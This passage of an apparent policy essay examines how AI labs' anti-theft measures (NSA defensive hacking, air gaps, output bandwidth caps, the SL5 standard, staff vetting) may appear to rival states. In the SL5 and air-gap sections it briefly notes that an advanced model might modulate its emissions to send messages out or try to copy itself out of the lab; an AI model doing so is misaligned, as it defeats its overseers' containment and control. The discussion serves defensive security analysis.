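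The Free Beacon also reported that in October 2009 the NSA got into a machine linked to the Third Department of the Chinese General Staff, China's counterpart to the NSA. The newspaper did not say whether this was one of the five. If it was, a request from network defenders led the NSA into a foreign military intelligence service.

The NSA fed what it learned into automated defenses. One system, installed on networks the agency protects, could block an attacker's traffic, slow it down, send back unexpected responses, or let the attacker believe he had succeeded when he had not reached his target. By 2011 the NSA was using it to block 28 major categories of threat. The system stopped a BYZANTINE HADES intrusion aimed at four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It was probably Tutelage, which Ars Technica's *NSA Hijacked Existing Malware To Spy On N.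 Korea* describes as monitoring traffic to and from military networks. Electrospaces' *NSA's TAO Division Codewords* names Tutelage as the defense against another of the BYZANTINE groups.

As part of these defenses, the NSA had also placed code on servers around the world, and a warning about an attack could trigger it. The code could then reset the attacker's connections, redirect their traffic or deliver malicious code to them. An engineer in Beijing who found that malicious code would be unlikely to see it as a defensive filter.

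BYZANTINE CANDOR is good evidence that intrusion helps defenders, but weaker evidence that they need it. The blocked attack on the four military leaders came under the broad HADES label, so it may have been unrelated to the five computers. The story also comes from the NSA's own documents. In a 2021 review of the book, Peters regretted that Buchanan had not told the story from several viewpoints. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese noticed the Americans, and Buchanan could only wonder what they would have thought.

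The United States also has other ways to watch attackers. Its partnerships with telecommunications companies let it collect traffic from the internet's main routers, and Canada's signals intelligence agency runs more than 200 sensors around the world for similar purposes. Buchanan infers that countries without such access need intrusions even more. But by the same reasoning, a defender who can learn enough by other means can give up some intrusions, so "necessitates" is too strong.

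Buchanan told Defense One that if firewalls stopped every intrusion, the United States would not need to break into Chinese networks to defend itself, and observers could easily tell defense from offense. He thought this was a long way off. Still, it suggests that a lab with strong security gives its government less reason to search foreign networks for thieves.

### Why a defensive purpose doesn't remove the threat

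Buchanan argues that observers usually can't tell an offensive intrusion from a defensive one because the difference is largely the intruder's intent. Both begin with hidden access to someone else's computers, and the code looks much the same.

A network intrusion poses a danger that mines and fortifications don't. In a passage that Peters quotes, Buchanan says that even if a state somehow concluded that an intrusion was purely defensive, a potential adversary would still be inside its network and could do harm later.

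An intruder could do serious harm even without careful preparation. Hackers have wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company. These attacks did less damage than tailored operations like Stuxnet, but Buchanan points out that each required no more access than a defensive intrusion does. So an agency that has broken into a thief's network to watch him could also wipe his computers.

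An intruder could also cause damage by mistake. Snowden claimed that Syria lost its internet connection in 2012 because someone trying to spy on it blundered. Buchanan couldn't confirm the details, but a network owner who knows such accidents are possible has reason to worry about even a well-meaning intruder.

*NSA's Offensive and Defensive Missions* (NSA, 2011), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes a case in which access that began with defense soon served another purpose. The case involved BYZANTINE RAPTOR, a different group of Asia-based hackers. In July 2009, analysts examining malicious files sent to Defense Department users found the internet address of a machine the hackers used to control their operations. They passed the address to Tailored Access Operations, which arranged to collect the data passing through the machine.

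That data included documents that China had stolen from the United Nations, so the NSA now had copies too. Its UN specialists used them to write three intelligence reports on prominent current events, none of which was needed to protect Defense Department computers. The newsletter described the result as a success for cooperation between the agency's offensive and defensive sides.

Offensive and defensive work had long overlapped at the NSA, though a government could promise to keep them apart. Dickie George, a former head of the agency's defensive directorate, said that offense and defense used "the same people, the same techniques", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*.

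Kello explains that in the classic security dilemma, a state could usually count its neighbor's tanks even if it didn't know its neighbor's intentions. With cyber weapons, it often knows neither the intentions nor the capabilities. Governments reveal that they have such weapons but keep secret what these can do and whom they might be used against, because a target that knew would fix the vulnerabilities. An intrusion is one of the few ways to find out, which gives states another reason to intrude.

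The claim that every intrusion is threatening is well supported if it means that an intruder in an important network gains some power to harm its owner. It is not well supported if it means that the owner always treats the intrusion as an outrage. Limn's *The Spy Who Pwned Me* relates that Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, called China's theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management "honorable espionage work". Officials whose own agencies do the same have a motive to be tolerant.

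China's public language has been harsher. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a "premeditated" cyberattack on the center that keeps the country's official time (The Hacker News, *MSS Claims NSA Used 42 Cyber Tools in Multi-Stage Attack*, 2025). The accusation is also propaganda, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately feared. Lindsay doubts that such fear leads to escalation at all.

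### Do attackers have the advantage?

If attackers have the advantage, cyberspace falls in the doubly dangerous cell of Jervis's table. Slayton and Kello both read Buchanan as believing that attackers do have the advantage.

Slayton found this surprising, because Buchanan spends a whole chapter on the difficulties attackers face. He notes that most successful intrusions use known flaws, which the victims could in principle have fixed, and he recommends better basic defenses, which would be of little use if attackers were bound to win. Slayton thinks the balance between offense and defense can only sensibly be judged between particular pairs of adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. Hackers can get into a network connected to the internet, and stay there, much more easily than into an isolated one in a hostile country, and a well-managed organization can defend itself more cheaply than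 a badly managed one. Her own study of Stuxnet found that it probably favored the defense, though it is often taken as proof of what attackers can do.

She also cited the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that an offensive advantage in cyberspace could make conquest harder. If armies depend more on computers and communications when they attack than when they defend, easy hacking would harm an invader more than a defender.

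Buchanan replied that he had not meant to claim a general advantage for offense, and he agreed that the balance is better assessed between pairs of adversaries. But he thought the true balance mattered little for his argument, because policymakers act on what they believe. Like Jervis, he gave the First World War as an example. He had found a widespread belief in offensive advantage among senior American officials, including Obama, and in analyses of Chinese doctrine.

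Slayton accepted that beliefs create the dilemma but asked where those beliefs come from. An official who says attackers have the advantage is often asking for more money and authority to attack, and security companies sell more products when their customers are afraid.

Buchanan's reply explains why states fear each other, but it doesn't answer every use of Slayton's point. Evidence might correct a fear that rests on a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't remove a real advantage for attackers. The actual balance between offense and defense also affects how much a state gains from defensive intrusions, since a state with good protection at home needs them less.

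Slayton's pairs suit AI labs well because RAND defines its security levels by the class of attacker each should stop. The most capable intelligence services would have a large advantage over a lab at SL2 but might have none over a lab at SL5. A general claim about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace would hide this difference.

### Intrusions with other motives

Slayton also objected to Buchanan's definition of the cybersecurity dilemma, in which states intrude to assure their own cybersecurity, because states intrude for many other reasons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, not to protect their own networks, and the United States also wanted an alternative to the bombing that some Israelis were calling for. Chinese industrial spies seek economic and sometimes military gain. Slayton acknowledged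 that Buchanan discusses such aims, but she thought he separated the mechanics of hacking too much from the strategies it serves.

Buchanan's response focused on the offense-defense balance and did not address this point. The point does not refute his three premises, but it changes what a victim should conclude from an intrusion. Suppose, to invent a number, that only one in ten of the American intrusions a Chinese analyst discovers was meant to protect American networks. An analyst who always assumed some other motive would be right nine times out of ten. His mistake about the tenth would be reasonable, and it would be hard to talk him out of it.

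This makes the danger look more like a side effect of ordinary spying than a misunderstanding between two frightened states. A government that broke into a foreign intelligence service's machines only to protect an AI lab would still be distrusted because of its other intrusions.

### What the argument means for a private lab

Buchanan wrote about states, partly because studies of the security dilemma traditionally focus on them, and partly because he thought states and their contractors had the most sophisticated hacking abilities.

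Kollars, who studies military technology, accepted states as a starting point but objected to stopping there. Skilled hackers may work for a government, a company or themselves, and sometimes for all of them in turn. Nye gives the example of Chinese hackers who worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening. The victim of an intrusion may therefore be unsure both what the intruder wants and how closely he is connected to a state. Investigators traced WannaCry, a program that locked hospital computers for ransom, to a group affiliated with North Korea, but it is unclear how far the North Korean government directed the attack.

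Kollars thought this uncertainty might have a calming effect, since a state may hold back from retaliating if the culprit could be a private group. It might help explain why the great powers have not fought the cyberwars that many people predicted.

Buchanan welcomed more research on private actors but doubted that they could match states. American intelligence has secret relationships with telecommunications companies that no individual could arrange. In 2015 China used the Great Firewall, its internet censorship system, to attack the software site GitHub. Buchanan was more impressed by private researchers' ability to expose state operations. Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be* recounts one example, the security company Mandiant's 2013 report on a prolific group of Chinese army hackers.

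Neither of them discussed AI labs, and applying the argument to labs requires some care. Buchanan notes that a company that suffers a break-in may not legally hack back, but a government may. His two premises about why states break in therefore describe the lab's government much better than they describe the lab. A lab that stays within the law can lock its doors, search its own network and report what it finds without entering a foreign network, so the theory gives little reason to worry about the lab's own actions.

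A foreign observer, however, may not separate the lab from its government so clearly. In China, for example, the military can mobilize civilian data centers and militias made up of people from cybersecurity firms, and the Ministry of State Security often employs contractors for its hacking, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). Chinese companies must also report newly discovered software flaws to the government before they tell the makers who could fix them. An analyst in Beijing who assumes that American labs have similar obligations will treat a lab's security team as part of American intelligence.

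He would have some American evidence to cite, such as a roundtable report from Dartmouth's Institute for Security, Technology and Society that calls for a system connecting private innovation with an expansion of lawful federal offensive operations. Buchanan, however, said in 2017 that private companies did not appear to want the government in their networks. But SL5 would probably require the government's help, so the labs with the best protection may also look the least independent of it.

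The uncertainty that Kollars describes as calming may therefore not last for AI labs. A foreign service that finds unexplained code on its machines might hesitate to blame Washington if the code could have come from anyone, but it would hesitate less if it had just stolen from a lab known to work with the NSA.

Even a lab that stays out of other networks can start an intrusion without meaning to. The operation against BYZANTINE RAPTOR began when defenders found an internet address in some malicious files and passed it on. The head of security in the earlier example has such an address, that of the rented server, and could give it to a government agency as part of an ordinary crime report. The agency could use it to break into the server, trace the thieves to their own network, and stay there to collect whatever else passed through. She might never learn that this had happened, and the foreign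 service would have little reason to believe her if she said she hadn't known.

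## Physical hardening, air gaps and limits on data leaving the lab

If the head of security spends her budget on the lab's own buildings and network instead of passing on the address of the rented server, she touches no foreign computer. Walls, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data should therefore be the easiest anti-theft measures for a rival to recognize as protective. A rival government may still dislike them, because they also block anyone who wants to know how far the lab has got.

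### How the measures work

The fullest public plan is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the nonprofit SL5 Task Force drafted in March 2026 with help from the labs' security staff, data center operators and government specialists. Under this plan, a lab keeps its weights in Weight Enclaves, groups of computers that do all the work that requires direct access to the weights, such as training and running the model. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't write and try out code inside it.

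The enclaves sit inside a larger research network, which can link several sites but is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A hacker abroad therefore can't reach the machines remotely and has to recruit an insider, break into a building, or hide something harmful in the equipment or data that the lab brings in. To guard against this last route, new data stays in a separate staging area until the lab has screened it. Traffic on cables between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

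The rooms follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with windows only where a safety code requires them. People enter through mantraps, small chambers with two interlocking doors that stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. They leave wireless devices, cameras and microphones outside.

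Computers give off radio waves and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes recover information from either. The countermeasures, known by the American code name TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room and equipment that smooths the power supply. The task force also wants racks in the enclaves to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. It worries that spies could pick up these signals, and that an advanced model could vary its own emissions to send messages out.

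A two-person rule protects against insiders. Nobody may be alone in the protected rooms, and two authorized people must approve important operations on the weights. The lab can split a cryptographic key between them so that neither can unlock the weights alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both, or recruit one and deceive the other, so the rule matters even if the lab screens its staff well.

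### How long it takes to copy the weights

A lab can also cap the speed at which data leaves an enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on checking AI treaties, credits the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024. A model's weights are an enormous file and its answers are short, so a link can be fast enough for the answers but far too slow for the weights. The task force wants hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder who controlled the software could lift a limit set in software. A hardware cap also slows a theft that nobody has detected.

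A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each taking up 16 bits, fills a file of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it over a link of 10 gigabits per second in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the lab caps the link at 1 megabit per second, copying the file takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The thief can shrink the file before copying it. The same paper cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka (2024), who found that compression to about one bit per weight is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the damaged copy afterwards. That would make the file 16 times smaller and cut the copying time to 12 days.

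But the lab can shrink its own traffic too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then compressed the text, which together reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. Doing this would let a lab lower the cap from 1 megabit to about 33 kilobits per second and still send out roughly as many answers.

| Speed of the link | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (125 gigabytes) |
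|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (no cap) | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 33 kilobits per second | 15 years | Nearly a year |

These times assume that the thief uses the link's full capacity. In practice, that would stop the lab's own answers from getting through, and somebody would investigate. If, to stay hidden, he used only a tenth of the capacity, every time in the table would be ten times longer.

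In a more extreme experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, a small model outside sends ten yes-or-no questions to a large one and receives only ten bits in reply. The small model closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of that gain may have had little to do with the large model, because the small model did nearly as well on several tests, and better on a few, when it answered its own questions. Ten bits are probably too few for serious research, but the experiment suggests that labs could reduce the bandwidth of their links.

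A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A lab that serves millions of customers from the same enclave needs a wide link, and a thief can use it. The cap also protects weights much better than the techniques behind them, because a one-megabyte research memo passes through a link of 1 megabit per second in eight seconds. A thief could also carry the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, so the cap does little without the guards and the two-person rule.

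### Why the SL5 Standard starts with buildings and chips

The March 2026 draft covers only part of what SL5 needs. The task force chose items that a lab can't add at short notice because they take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and the organization to run them. Shielding should go into the walls when they are built. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. The task force found that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help keep their memory private, and the makers of such chips don't promise protection against physical attack.

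The task force aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is planning mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from what its best model discovers internally than from selling access to the model, so it could tolerate a low-bandwidth link to the outside.

The draft gives no number for the cap. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance cable against the most capable states. If no one can, labs that train one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them, perhaps daily, or give up such training. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, without settling whether that provides any real assurance.

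### What labs report having adopted

The measures labs say they have taken are much more modest. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls under ASL-3, a tier of the company's own safety policy. They include two-person approval for access to the weights, a rule that only approved software may run, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth.

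Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and admitted in the accompanying report that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company may fall short even of its own policy, and quotes a passage that excludes sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. A foreign intelligence service would very likely use such an insider.

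Anthropic's account is unusually specific. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that the developers' voluntary approaches were inconsistent and doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests interest but doesn't show that either company has adopted it.

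Some of the equipment is still a research goal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module to store them ranked eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first. If a government adopts one, rivals will see the labs' new physical defenses alongside a threat of punishment, which may look less peaceful than the defenses alone.

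### How the measures fare on the four questions

These measures mostly act on the lab's own premises. The main exception is the supply chain, because under the SL5 draft, labs should assess their suppliers and screen some of the suppliers' staff. Labs do this through contracts, without secretly entering suppliers' networks.

The measures also collect almost nothing about outsiders. A mantrap records who enters the building, and a bandwidth meter counts the lab's own data. The task force wants to protect the models from tampering and disruption as well as theft, and says that states have strong incentives to prevent rivals from acquiring AI that can do research. The same barriers help to contain a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab, although the draft does not yet include specific measures against that.

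Some of these measures are easier to see from outside than others. A satellite can photograph a fence or a new building, but not a bandwidth cap, a signed program or a two-person rule. Foreign analysts can learn from the published standard which measures to expect, but not which labs have complied. A spy who already has access to a lab's network may get the most direct evidence of an air gap, by losing the connection.

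Nobody can use physical hardening, air gaps or limits on outgoing data to carry out an attack. At most, the owner of a shielded room could use it to develop weapons in secret.

By these tests, hardening is about as close to Jervis's forts as computer security comes. Karl Mueller's paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), treats both hardening and the concealment of facilities as a familiar form of deterrence, which discourages an attack by making success look unlikely. The two serve the same purpose for the lab's owner, but concealment creates a problem for rivals that hardening doesn't.

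### What a rival loses when it can't see inside

The case against hardening comes from a theory of deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The paper argues that no great power would accept a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. States would therefore sabotage any project that came too close, and knowing this, each would hold back.

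The scheme depends on weak defenses. A state must first spy on a rival's project to learn how advanced it is. It may then steal weights or secretly sabotage a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardened data centers to the missile shields that the superpowers gave up in 1972, and recommend formal understandings not to build such fortifications. They want labs to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they consider security against the most capable states implausible and say that attempting it would raise the risk of escalation.

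Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this reasoning to the labs' security levels, arguing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue level 5. Without level 5 security, rivals could see more of each other's projects and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need of missiles. Delaney adds that a country that can still steal weights late in the race may never fall far behind, and so may see no reason to attack. An effective air gap would also prevent that theft, removing this reason for restraint.

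The comparison with missile shields holds only if AI would give one country dominance. If several countries have AI of similar strength, a sealed data center is more like a hardened missile site. The disagreement is therefore more about what the lab will eventually build than about its physical security.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of the theory but doubts that states can see each other's progress well enough to make it work. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch but an unreliable guide to progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and expect a breakthrough when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service. It might also miss a better algorithm, as many officials apparently did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025.

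The first mistake could provoke needless sabotage, and the second could let a rival win unnoticed. Progress could also come too fast for spies to report it in time, and many separate labs are harder to watch than one. Hardening would make this worse by hiding the algorithms and test results that could correct a wrong guess, while leaving the data centers visible from orbit. A government that feared a breakthrough would then have to decide whether to wait or attack without reliable evidence of its rival's progress.

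### What a cautious owner would do

A lab with no ambition to dominate anyone would build the same defenses. It has to fear criminals, extortionists and disloyal employees, and it can't keep them out while leaving itself open to foreign analysts. AI Frontiers concedes that there is only a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to reach advanced AI first. The theory of MAIM gives a cautious owner another reason to protect a project, since it holds that states will sabotage advanced AI projects. Even the rival benefits in part, because a cap on outgoing data makes it harder for an American model to escape, which is one of the two outcomes the rival is supposed to fear.

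How much an air gap should change a foreign analyst's mind depends on how much more or less likely he thinks a lab preparing a dash for superintelligence is to use one than a merely cautious lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he starts with a 20% chance that a lab is preparing a dash, or odds of 1 to 4. If he thinks such a lab is twice as likely as a cautious one to seal itself off, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. If he thinks it is half as likely, they fall to 1 to 8, or 11%.

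Both beliefs are defensible. Delaney recommends early hardening to people who want the United States to race, which suggests that racers would harden. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that security against the most capable states would take years of extreme focus and drive away foreign talent, and a lab in a hurry might not accept that. The analyst should therefore probably leave his estimate near 20%.

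That answers the charge that hardening looks aggressive, but not the objection about observability. The air gap doesn't change the analyst's estimate, but it makes the estimate harder to improve. His government may be unable to tolerate a 20% chance of being dominated, and its spies can no longer find out whether the true figure is 2% or 60%. The air gap can therefore make his government less safe, even if the government recognizes it as a defense.

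How much this matters depends on whether MAIM describes the real world. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% that China would then attack AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and 60% that the United States would back down. Together, these give about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that the second depends on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Still, on his figures, MAIM is more likely than not to fail even if hardening doesn't undermine it, and theft is already a problem.

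Deliberately weak security is also a poor way to inform a rival, because it informs every other capable intruder too and lets the rival steal or sabotage what it came to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to agree on inspections so that states don't have to rely on spying alone. Hardening a lab's defenses makes agreed inspections more urgent but also harder, because inspectors have to get past the same barriers.

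### Scale, siting and timing

A rival can learn more from the kind of hardening a lab chooses than from the fact that it hardens at all. One useful clue is whether a measure stops theft or only an attack. Burying a data center helps protect it from missiles but does little to stop a bribed engineer from stealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An owner who pays that much evidently expects someone to try to destroy the site, and a rival will wonder what the owner plans to do that would provoke an attack. The owner may simply be afraid, but bandwidth caps and mantraps, which guard against theft, don't give a rival the same reason for suspicion.

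Observers can learn less from a site's remoteness than they might expect. The same three strategists recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, but they warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, in a desert compound that satellites could easily see, would alarm China. The compound would be alarming because a government would be gathering its best researchers there with the stated goal of a monopoly. A company's data center in the same desert would be much less alarming, unless it stood on a military base.

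Even without soldiers, a lab at SL5 would look somewhat like a government facility. It would have rooms built to the intelligence agencies' rules, and the task force suggests that encryption devices certified by the NSA may be preferable if the government cooperates. The draft's acknowledgments include Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Government inspectors might give better assurance than a company's own security chief, but they would make the lab look more like a state project. An outsider would have trouble checking whether it was one, because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart.

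The suddenness of the hardening may be the most revealing clue. A lab would apply SL5 to models that pass a capability threshold, mainly when it is about to automate its research. If such a lab cut its outside links and moved its staff into shielded rooms within six months, a foreign service could reasonably conclude that the lab believed it was close to that point. The conclusion might well be correct, though it would concern the lab's progress and not its motive. The rival state would also draw this conclusion just as it was about to lose its view of the project and its chance to interfere, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of a closing window can tempt states to act.

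A lab could avoid sending this signal by hardening early and on a published schedule, before its models approach any threshold. SL5 would then slow its research for years before it strictly needed the protection. The task force's plan would spread construction over several years, which helps, but a lab that finished the buildings and waited until the last moment to seal them would still cause alarm.

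## Personnel vetting and the monitoring of staff

Air gaps and bandwidth caps can't stop an engineer from remembering what he worked on, so a lab also has to decide whom to trust with its secrets, which requires information about its staff. A rival state probably vets its own weapons scientists and would expect a lab to do something similar. But unlike physical barriers, vetting produces files on people, some of whom are the rival's citizens or have family in its country.

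### How secrets leave with people

A spy can get the weights from an insider who copies the file or lends out his credentials, though the two-person rule makes both harder. Methods are harder to protect because an insider can leak them without copying anything. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on their July 2026 RAND report said that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

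Many engineers need to know a lab's secret training methods to do their work, so the lab can't lock those methods in a server, and the knowledge leaves with anyone who changes jobs. Former employees may not realize that what they know is a secret. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, but with those he can apply it to every model he trains afterwards.

The report lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's earlier list for model weights. Five of the six new ones involve talking to people, watching them or listening to them. They include former employees, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation toward what he wants to know. The 20 experts were more worried about human intelligence than about any other kind of threat. Their ratings are judgements, not counts of actual leaks,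 and only three of the 20 specialized in human intelligence.

The labs appear to share the worry. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes training sessions in which OpenAI staff hear about a spy who keeps turning up at a playground with a child, makes small talk with an employee and asks about work. In one real case, a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets and giving them to China.

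The RAND report defines five security levels for methods, matched to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds for staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements |
| 2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, security training, exit procedures for people who leave |
| 3 | Background screening for sensitive roles, software that flags unusual behavior, spot checks, projects sealed off from one another under codewords |
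| 4 | Surveillance of travel, meetings and messages, reporting of relationships, compulsory vacations, searches at the exit |
| 5 | Access only for people cleared by a single country's system, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Mandatory vacations help because a stand-in may notice what the usual employee was hiding. Sealing off projects limits what any one spy can take, which matters because planted employees are, according to the report, difficult to detect. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures provide security and are costly, but disagreed about whether they are worth it.

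### The steps of vetting

A lab can carry out some of these checks itself, but the most searching ones usually belong to the state.

| Step | Who usually does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and status check | Employer | Nationality, visa status, matches with government watch lists |
| Background check | Employer or a firm it hires; the state for a security clearance | Criminal record, finances, past employment |
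| Interviews with contacts | State investigators | Names of friends and relatives, and what they say about the applicant |
| Polygraph | The state, for some applicants | Answers to personal questions and the body's reactions to them |
| Continuous monitoring | Employer on its own systems; the state for people with clearances | Records of files opened, doors used, trips taken and messages sent |
| Reporting of foreign contacts | Employee, to the employer or the state | A list of the people the employee knows abroad |

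A standard US government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Investigators look for debts, crimes and ties that someone could exploit. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) suggests that, for their most sensitive jobs, labs adapt the government's criteria, which include foreign influence, preference for a foreign country and financial vulnerability.

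Google and OpenAI stepped up their screening of staff and applicants in 2024, as Saxena reported in *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. Strider Technologies, which sells such screening, collects data on how foreign agencies target businesses and uses it to flag individuals for a closer look. OpenAI tightened its vetting again in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

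A check at hiring misses anyone a foreign intelligence service recruits later. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk and to watch for unusual behavior. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official American definition of an insider threat, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so monitoring has to look for careless employees as well as disloyal ones. The US government monitors what users do on all its classified networks and keeps vetting people after clearing them.

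At RAND's level 4, a lab would similarly compare building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. But a lab that reads an engineer's messages may also be reading those of people outside the lab, such as his sister in Chengdu.

Contact reporting relies on employees' honesty. Staff at Los Alamos, the secret town where American scientists built the first atomic bomb, had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that people with access to a lab's most sensitive methods disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion.

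Even good screening mostly flags innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 2,000 employees, four of them spies, and that its screening flags three-quarters of the spies and 5% of everyone else. It would flag three spies and about 100 innocent people. To tell them apart, the lab would have to investigate all 103, including their finances, friends and families.

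Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many spies work at the labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that China has spies in American labs at 90%. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

### Who else could use the files

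Vetting mainly covers the lab's own staff, but interviews and message monitoring also involve people outside the lab, some of them abroad. Vetting also collects far more information than physical security measures do. A mantrap records when an engineer enters, while a vetting file may list the engineer's debts, romantic partners and relatives who depend on a foreign government.

Vetting shows where an employee is open to pressure, and intelligence services look for the same weaknesses when they recruit agents. Suppose an engineer reports that an old classmate now works at DeepSeek. The lab's security team needs to know whether the classmate might ask the engineer for secrets, while an American intelligence officer reading the same report might wonder whether the engineer could get secrets from the classmate.

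The danger a vetting file poses to a rival depends on who holds it. A lab has little use for information about a Chinese engineer's classmate, but an intelligence agency can use it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community to help willing companies secure their most advanced models. It listed staff vetting as one form of help.

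A lab has good reasons to accept government help with vetting. Only the government is likely to know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. California law is another reason. An employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose it, get written consent and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company shouldn't show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

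Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would solve the lab's legal problem, protect intelligence sources, and keep gossip about employees' families out of the personnel office. But a foreign service would have most reason to suspect this arrangement, because it leaves the most revealing files with agencies that recruit spies.

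An agency that already held vetting files could quickly use them for espionage, since one office would need only to pass a name to another. There is no public case of an American agency recruiting an agent through a lab's vetting program, so the risk is inferred from how such files could be used. But intelligence services do value these files. The records that China stole from the US Office of Personnel Management included background investigations of government employees.

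A rival government would also get a lopsided view of the program. It can't see most of the monitoring, but its citizens who work at the lab know what investigators asked them and can talk about it at home. Its analysts might therefore hear a lot about questions on relatives in Shanghai without learning that investigators asked American colleagues the same questions.

Ordinary vetting provides almost no evidence about a lab's motives, because cautious and aggressive labs would both want to know whom they employ. Even state-run vetting provides little evidence, since a cautious lab would want the government's help too. But it has a larger effect on intelligence-gathering capability, because it can give an intelligence service new leads.

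### Screening by nationality

A lab could avoid much of this inquiry by simply refusing sensitive jobs to Chinese citizens. The cost would be high, because the field depends so heavily on researchers from China. The available figures measure different groups:

- Nearly 50% of top-tier AI researchers worldwide come from China, going by where they took their first degree, according to AI Frontiers.
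- Researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, and Americans 37%, in figures from the think tank MacroPolo that Antena 3 reported.
- About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Georgetown research center cited by Just Security.

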